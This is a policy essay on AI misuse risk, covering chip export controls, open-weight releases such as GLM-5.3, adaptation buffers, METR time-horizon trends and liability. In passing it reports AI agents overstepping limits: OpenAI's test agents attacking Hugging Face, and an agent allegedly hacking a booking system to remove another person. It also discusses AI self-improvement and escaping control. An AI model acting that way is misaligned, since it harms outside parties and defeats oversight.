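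Chinese companies had partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

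That would slow Moonshot down, but it would do less to limit what people can download. Suppose a laboratory is four months behind the frontier each time it releases a model and falls a month further behind every month until the next release. Its average lag is seven months if it releases a model every six months, and ten if it releases one a year. The rule would then add three months to the average lag, or less if another company released a model in between, just as GLM-5.3 appeared a month after Kimi K3.

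Some chips also get past the controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. GLM-5.3 shows that a company can improve a model a great deal without training a new base model, though the extra training may still have used a lot of computing power.

Chip controls do almost nothing once a model's weights are public. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that a government can hardly control the spread of a dangerous open model once it exists. But they go too far if they mean that restriction achieves nothing, because it can delay the model's creation.

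The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* accepts that chip controls will not hold. It recommends focusing policy on the places where people use models, such as monitored cloud services, and encouraging open-source tools for defence. These two proposals are in tension, because a criminal who runs an open model at home doesn't use a cloud service that anyone could monitor.

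Restraint by developers and their own governments may be more promising. Z.ai held back its weights for two weeks, and Moonshot filtered its data. Baptista reports that in October China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find software flaws. The controls are only a draft, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after they were proposed. But the proposal shows that the Chinese government has its own reasons to limit some of this spread, which makes an agreement with the United States less far-fetched than it looked in 2025.

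### What should trigger a change of course

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course on open releases "if the trajectory of AI changes", but they don't say which change would be enough. Since nobody can recall a released model, governments have to base that decision on a test done before release.

For cybersecurity, the test could be whether a model can reliably break into fully updated, widely used software faster than the software's suppliers can send out patches. GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox but not for Chrome. Passing the test would justify delaying a model's release for months while trusted defenders use it, but probably not banning its release permanently, because patches make a given model less dangerous over time, at least to organisations that install them. Z.ai's two-week delay was too short, judging by how slowly open-source maintainers patched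 the flaws that Anthropic reported.

The rule should be stricter for biology. If a controlled laboratory trial showed that a model greatly increased the number of beginners who could produce a virus, delaying release by a few months would not help much. The developer should keep the weights closed until screening, stockpiles and other defences are much stronger. The trial would have to test the model without its refusals, since anyone who downloaded it could remove them.

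A trigger is useful only if somebody has the power to act on it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models. Congress could extend it to American developers of open models, but the leading open models are Chinese. The US government could stop American websites from hosting them, but criminals would find copies elsewhere, so the ban would inconvenience defenders more. The US would need China's cooperation to prevent a release like GLM-5.3.

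## Whether defences can keep pace with AI capabilities

Another release like GLM-5.3 could come within months unless the United States and China agree to hold such models back. Defenders would ideally finish their work before then, but that work can take anywhere from days to more than a decade.

| Case | Who had to act | How long the defence takes | When attackers could have the capability | Whether the harm is reversible |
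|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in open-source software | Maintainers, many of them volunteers | 12% of reports patched seven months after Glasswing began | Within five months of Glasswing's start | Software yes, stolen data no |
| PHP2Shell | PHP's team, distributors, website operators | 71 days to a fix, then days to years to install it | 67 days after the report | Software yes, stolen data no |
| Weak encryption | Suppliers and almost every organisation | Until 2035 on most official timetables | Unknown | Not for messages somebody has already copied |
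| Attacks on hospitals and water systems | Tens of thousands of operators, many of them small | Years, where anyone can pay | Now; earlier attacks needed no AI | Services yes, deaths no |
| Toxins disguised from DNA screening | Microsoft, software makers, DNA suppliers | Ten months | At once, with free tools | No, but the damage stays local |
| An engineered pandemic | Governments | 326 days for a Covid-19 vaccine | Unknown | No |
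| AI persuasion | AI companies, platforms, schools, the press | Minutes for a warning, years for local newspapers | Now | Opinions mostly drift back; election results stand |
| AI-written lawsuits | Judges and legislators | One to seven years for past reforms | Litigants had it from November 2022 | Often, on appeal |

Repairs were quickest when a few capable organisations made them for everyone else, as Microsoft and PHP's paid developers did. They took years when thousands of organisations each had to act, or when a legislature had to. Technical difficulty mattered much less than who had to act. NIST, for example, published replacements for today's public-key encryption in 2024, and most of the remaining work is finding and removing the old methods.

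### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts most of the argument for strict controls. She agrees that AI may soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must keep models that could enable such attacks out of circulation indefinitely.

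Toner's reason is that matching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper over time, even as the best models get more expensive to train. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few very large developers, but to control a fixed capability, such as guiding a beginner through making a virus, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this with a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Eventually inspectors would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

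The adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before a capability spreads, can begin before any model demonstrates the capability if somebody forecasts it clearly. Toner therefore sees two ways to lengthen the buffer, delaying the spread and improving the forecast. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps beginners make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to giving such help. The laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for beginners, so her forecast may have been early. An early forecast would do little harm here, since screening and stockpiles are useful anyway.

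A simple model makes the idea more precise. Suppose attackers get a capability *B* months after defenders see it coming, and the defence takes *D* months from the same moment. Society is then exposed for

*D* − *B* months if *D* is larger than *B*, and not at all otherwise.

The first known attempt to exploit PHP2Shell came 67 days after researchers reported the flaw, and the fix came after 71 days. An operator who installed the fix at once was therefore exposed for four days, and one who took 32 days to install it, the median Verizon found for equipment at the edge of company networks, was exposed for 36 days.

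The figures for open-source software are much worse. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. At the end of August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing attacks in Anthropic's tests, so *B* is a little under five months. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 99 a month. At that rate, they would need another 45 months to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if no more arrived. *D* for the last flaw would then be about 52 months, and the exposure would last nearly four years.

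That overstates the danger, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers probably fix the worst flaws first. But it shows that *D* is a wide range, and attackers can concentrate on the slow end. The model also measures only time and leaves out damage. PHP's exposure caused no known breach at a real organisation in the first few days because the attack was hard to carry out, whereas a week of exposure to a contagious virus could be a disaster. Mosca's condition for encryption is the same comparison with a term added for how long a secret has to last.

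The two cases need different remedies. PHP's team was nearly finished when attackers arrived, so four more days of secrecy would have protected every operator who updated promptly. Three more months of delay would shorten the open-source exposure by only three months, while doubling the rate at which maintainers patch would shorten it by nearly two years.

### How much each buffer has to absorb

AI capabilities keep improving while defenders work. METR measures this progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. If open models lag six months behind closed ones, the closed models' horizon grows about 3.2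 times during that lag. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would mean growth of only about 1.8 times over the same six months.

Defenders prepare for the model they have seen. By the time its abilities are widely available, the best models can handle tasks about three times as long, and defenders may already have a new danger to prepare for. For illustration, suppose every doubling brings one new capability that needs its own defence, and each defence takes ten months, as the repair of DNA screening software did. Defenders would be working on about three defences at a time, compared with one or two at the older pace. Toner worries about this kind of overlap. If several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances".

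The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest.

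A tripled horizon is harder to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with each doubling. Doublings are therefore more comparable today than they were for the weak models of a few years ago, but they still don't measure how much harm a model could do.

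AI performance on real work may also fall far short of test results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own update found that models had weaknesses on tasks without checkable results. METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

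These corrections are less reassuring about hacking than about most other work. An attacker can tell at once whether an attack program works, so hacking is one of the checkable tasks on which models improve fastest. An attacker also doesn't need 80% reliability. A model that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. METR's trend is therefore a better guide to cyberattacks than to biology, where experiments are slow and failures are hard to interpret.

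### Why slow adoption hurts defenders

Under the "normal technology" thesis, society should have time to adjust because organisations adopt AI slowly. But most defenders are organisations too. A hospital that needs years to approve an AI diagnostic tool will also be slow to approve an AI security tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not restrain criminals, but slow adoption also makes *D* longer for everyone the criminals attack. If the thesis is right about how slowly hospitals and water companies adopt AI, resilience measures will have less time to work.

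Attackers also face some obstacles, as the cost of the Firefox experiment and the beginners' failures in the laboratory trial show. Their advantage over defenders is greatest when they can do the whole job in software and try again after each failure.

Besides having a head start with new models and with their own code, defenders can work together openly and call the police. They can also distribute fixes automatically. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, most users get the fix without having to decide whether to install it, and no committee has to approve it for them.

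Many familiar security controls also remain effective. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that cybersecurity experts expect such controls to contain most of the danger from AI agents. That seems right for organisations that use those controls, but the water authority in Aliquippa did not, and thousands of others may be no better prepared.

AI can shorten *D* by finding flaws, drafting repairs and reading alerts at night. How much it helps depends on how much of the delay comes from such work. Suppose a fix takes 10 days to write and 30 to test, approve and install. A tool that writes it ten times as fast reduces the total from 40 days to 31. With the same speedup, an attacker whose entire 40-day job is writing and testing code might finish in four days. Customers of Claude Security patched flaws quickly because they controlled their own code and could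 act on the tool's findings. A water department may also have to wait for its budget to be approved or its pump controllers to be replaced, and AI can't do either.

Toner thinks frontier models can partly defend against weaker ones, but her cybersecurity suggestions also include large training programmes for infrastructure operators and plans for recovering from an attack on the whole economy. Both would take years, which is a reason to begin them before a particular threat appears.

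### The AI Futures Project's objections

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, doubts that society will get even this much time. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the thesis, argues that the boldest adopters set the speed of change. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to hospitals and courts that still use simple statistical tools. The AI Futures Project replies that individuals have bypassed these institutions, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which millions of people kept using after a 2025 update led it to call itself "MechaHitler".

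Using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one, so these figures don't refute the claim that large economic effects will take decades. The figures matter more for safety, because one reckless adopter can harm people who were careful. The AI Futures Project is most concerned about adoption by AI companies, politicians and their staff, and armed forces. The thesis leaves out military AI, and the critics argue that nobody can dismiss an arms race without considering the military.

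The reply also questions whether spreading AI widely makes a country more resilient. It suggests that a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The cases give this some support, since the fastest repairs came from a few suppliers that could act for everyone. But CrowdStrike's faulty update spread quickly for the same reason. Several independent products, each with a supplier that can update it quickly, would preserve much of the benefit of fast repairs and of limiting how far a faulty update spreads.

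#### Self-improvement

The larger disagreement is about AI that does AI research. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin repeatedly improving itself within 2 to 10 years, producing systems that make any earlier judgement about AI's limits irrelevant. Slow adoption would do little to stop this, because AI companies are lightly regulated and their staff are already expert users.

New evidence has made the critics more confident. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's November finding that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expect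 that, without a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring AI researchers so good that a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up the AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

The evidence is weaker than the forecasts suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found informative, and METR says much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. A company can also double its speed without being close to replacing its researchers, since progress might stall on the tasks AI does badly.

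Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply is that faster research does not mean faster effects on society, because benefits and harms arise mostly when people deploy AI. They also expect automation to increase gradually, since AI research already relies heavily on AI. The AI Futures Project answers that its forecasts contain no sudden jump either, but that continuous change can still be dangerously fast. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on METR's open-ended tasks.

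The point about deployment is persuasive for new medicines or changes in employment, which depend on factories, trials and managers, but much less so for hacking. An AI company can create a system that is better at hacking without anyone else adopting anything, and the rest of society then has to respond at its own pace. If self-improvement kept shortening the doubling time, a defence that always took ten months to complete would eventually be out of date before it was finished.

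The 2025 essay predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. That prediction already looks doubtful. The AI Futures Project saw no reason why human ability should be the limit. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, AI increased charitable donations by three times as much as professional canvassers did. This is some evidence against the prediction but does not settle it, because giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very mild sacrifice.

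#### Speculative risks

The third objection concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's category of speculative risk, which includes catastrophic misalignment but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Someone who knew the future would put the probability of either catastrophe at 0% or 100%.

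The critics cite early March 2020 as an example of what can go wrong. Some commentators then thought a global pandemic was too speculative to plan for because predicting one required unproven assumptions about how the coronavirus would spread outside China. Waiting for proof can use up most of the available time. If infections double every three days, a government that waits nine days for better evidence faces eight times as many infections.

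For speculative risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research that could settle whether the danger is real, and measures that help either way. That is a good answer when such measures would be enough. When only a burdensome restriction would work, someone still has to decide under uncertainty, and the fact that the risk is speculative doesn't show that the restriction is wrong. The AI Futures Project accepts that measures become less valuable as the danger gets more distant and harder to foresee, but it doesn't accept that their value falls to zero.

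Despite these objections, the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". It denies wanting to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, because it expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised in September 2026

The hacking incidents of 2026 prompted Kapoor and Narayanan to review their framework in an essay. They say they were too trusting that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They had also underplayed "jaggedness", AI's tendency to be far better at some tasks than others, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve at hacking.

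The admission about testing affects the resilience agenda most. An adaptation buffer depends on defenders learning of a capability before anyone uses it against them. OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they attacked Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, the attack was also the first demonstration of the capability, so it had no buffer. Toner intends adaptation buffers for misuse by people and is much less optimistic that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control.

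Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that the incidents were mainly a security failure, and they reject the idea that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic. They want governments to identify particular dangers and defend against each. They consider cyberattack urgent because, unlike most dangers, it is something agents can carry out on their own. They still hold that dangerous behaviour becomes visible early, a view they call the "continuity hypothesis". They also think companies would do more good by spending extra money on controlling agents than on aligning them.

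In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said they would reconsider restrictions on AI that finds software flaws if the offence-defence balance in cybersecurity were upset. They now consider it plausible that better agents will upset it, but for now they would rather try to tilt the balance back toward defenders. It would help to know how long they would try this before considering restrictions.

#### Liability and company standards

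Kapoor and Narayanan propose making AI companies liable for their agents, but the difficult part is setting the standard of fault. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause (strict liability) or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. In one example, an Australian asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. Courts may also have to divide responsibility among several companies.

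Strict liability suits testing incidents better, because a victim such as Hugging Face can't easily find out what precautions OpenAI took. It would also give a company a reason to fix dangers that only its staff know about. The burden might be too heavy for a small business that uses another company's model, so legislators could apply strict liability to the developer and the milder rule to its customers.

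Liability is less useful for several other cases in the table. Nobody could collect the cost of a pandemic from one company. A victim of an attack that used an open-weight model might never identify the attacker, and the model's developer might be in another country.

Kapoor and Narayanan therefore also want standards for how AI companies organise themselves. They describe these as a key way to "pace the frontier", borrowing Amodei's phrase, and to end the industry's habit of moving fast and breaking things. They worry less about a lack of methods for preventing such incidents than about companies' failure to use the methods they have. A useful standard might give one named person the authority to stop a test, and might require the company to tell affected outsiders within a day.

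Such standards would slow companies down, but they are a fairly modest intervention by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria, because they respond to harm that has already occurred and place the burden on the firms responsible for it. The standards would not restrain a foreign developer that ignored them.

### Measuring readiness

Researchers now regularly estimate *B* by comparing open models with closed ones. *D* is much harder to estimate, as the difficulty of counting repaired PHP servers showed.

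The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects safeguards to fail sometimes, so it considers society's capacity to absorb and recover from the resulting harm. Its examples of ways to build this capacity include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. A government could adopt all of these measures and still not know whether it could stop an attack.

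The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which researchers proposed in 2025, is one way to organise the measurement. It uses methods from disaster research and indicators of a country's vulnerability, capacity to cope and capacity to adapt. For Ireland's health service in 2021, the 30,000 computers running Windows 7 would count as vulnerability, the staff's ability to work on paper as capacity to cope, and whatever the service changed afterwards as capacity to adapt. An AI company could also use such an assessment to judge whether a model that is safe enough for one country would be too dangerous in another.

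Indicators can still be badly wrong. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped to produce, ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Both then had more Covid-19 deaths per person than most rich countries. Countries earned points for having laboratories and plans, but that didn't guarantee their leaders would use them well.

Timed exercises would be harder to cheat on. A regulator could ask a sample of hospitals to install a harmless test update and record how long each one takes. It could also order mock attacks on suppliers, similar to the ones NIST will run for DNA screening. Results from the slowest tenth of hospitals would be more informative than the average, because attackers look for the weakest ones.

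### Proposals to buy time

If the results are poor, a government can try to shorten *D* or lengthen *B*. Toner supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, including the current practice of temporarily keeping the newest models private. Kapoor and colleagues similarly write in their November essay that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts", but they criticise those who treat slower AI progress as society's main protection.

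Amodei proposes a different kind of delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law requiring leading companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training.

If a company produces a new generation of models every six months and the rule adds three months to each cycle, progress would slow by roughly a third. METR's doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to 5.4, so models would improve by a factor of about 2.2 during a six-month buffer instead of 3.2. The real effect would probably be smaller, because human researchers and older models could keep working during the wait.

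But slowing the leaders can shorten the buffer if their followers stay on schedule. Suppose an open-weight developer normally matches a new ability six months after the leader. If the leader arrives three months later than planned and the follower is on time, defenders get only three months' notice of a capability that spreads just as early as before. The AI Futures Project regards the narrower gap as a benefit of regulating large companies, since it helps open models to compete. For anyone relying on adaptation buffers it is a drawback, unless good forecasts replace the lost warning or the followers slow down too. The AI Futures Project also mentions treaties under which the United States and China would both slow down, which would avoid the problem if both complied.

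Delaying a model's wide release lengthens *B* more directly, especially if trusted defenders can use the model in the meantime. Project Glasswing worked this way, and Mozilla gained a great deal from it. The order that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also delayed access, but took the stronger model away from the defenders who had it. A delay complements resilience when defenders keep their tools and have the staff to use the extra time, but conflicts with it when they lose those tools. Marchant and Stevens think a society needs less precaution once it has an effective resilience system, which also supports some delay until then.

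Delay could still become an excuse for doing nothing. Restricting a few companies costs the public budget very little, while repairs need money every year, so legislators may be tempted to pass the restriction and postpone the repairs. They could reduce that risk by publishing, with each delay, a list of the repairs that must be made before it ends, and by funding them. Otherwise, a 90-day wait might help a company like Mozilla, which has engineers ready to use the time, but would do little for a water department with one technician.
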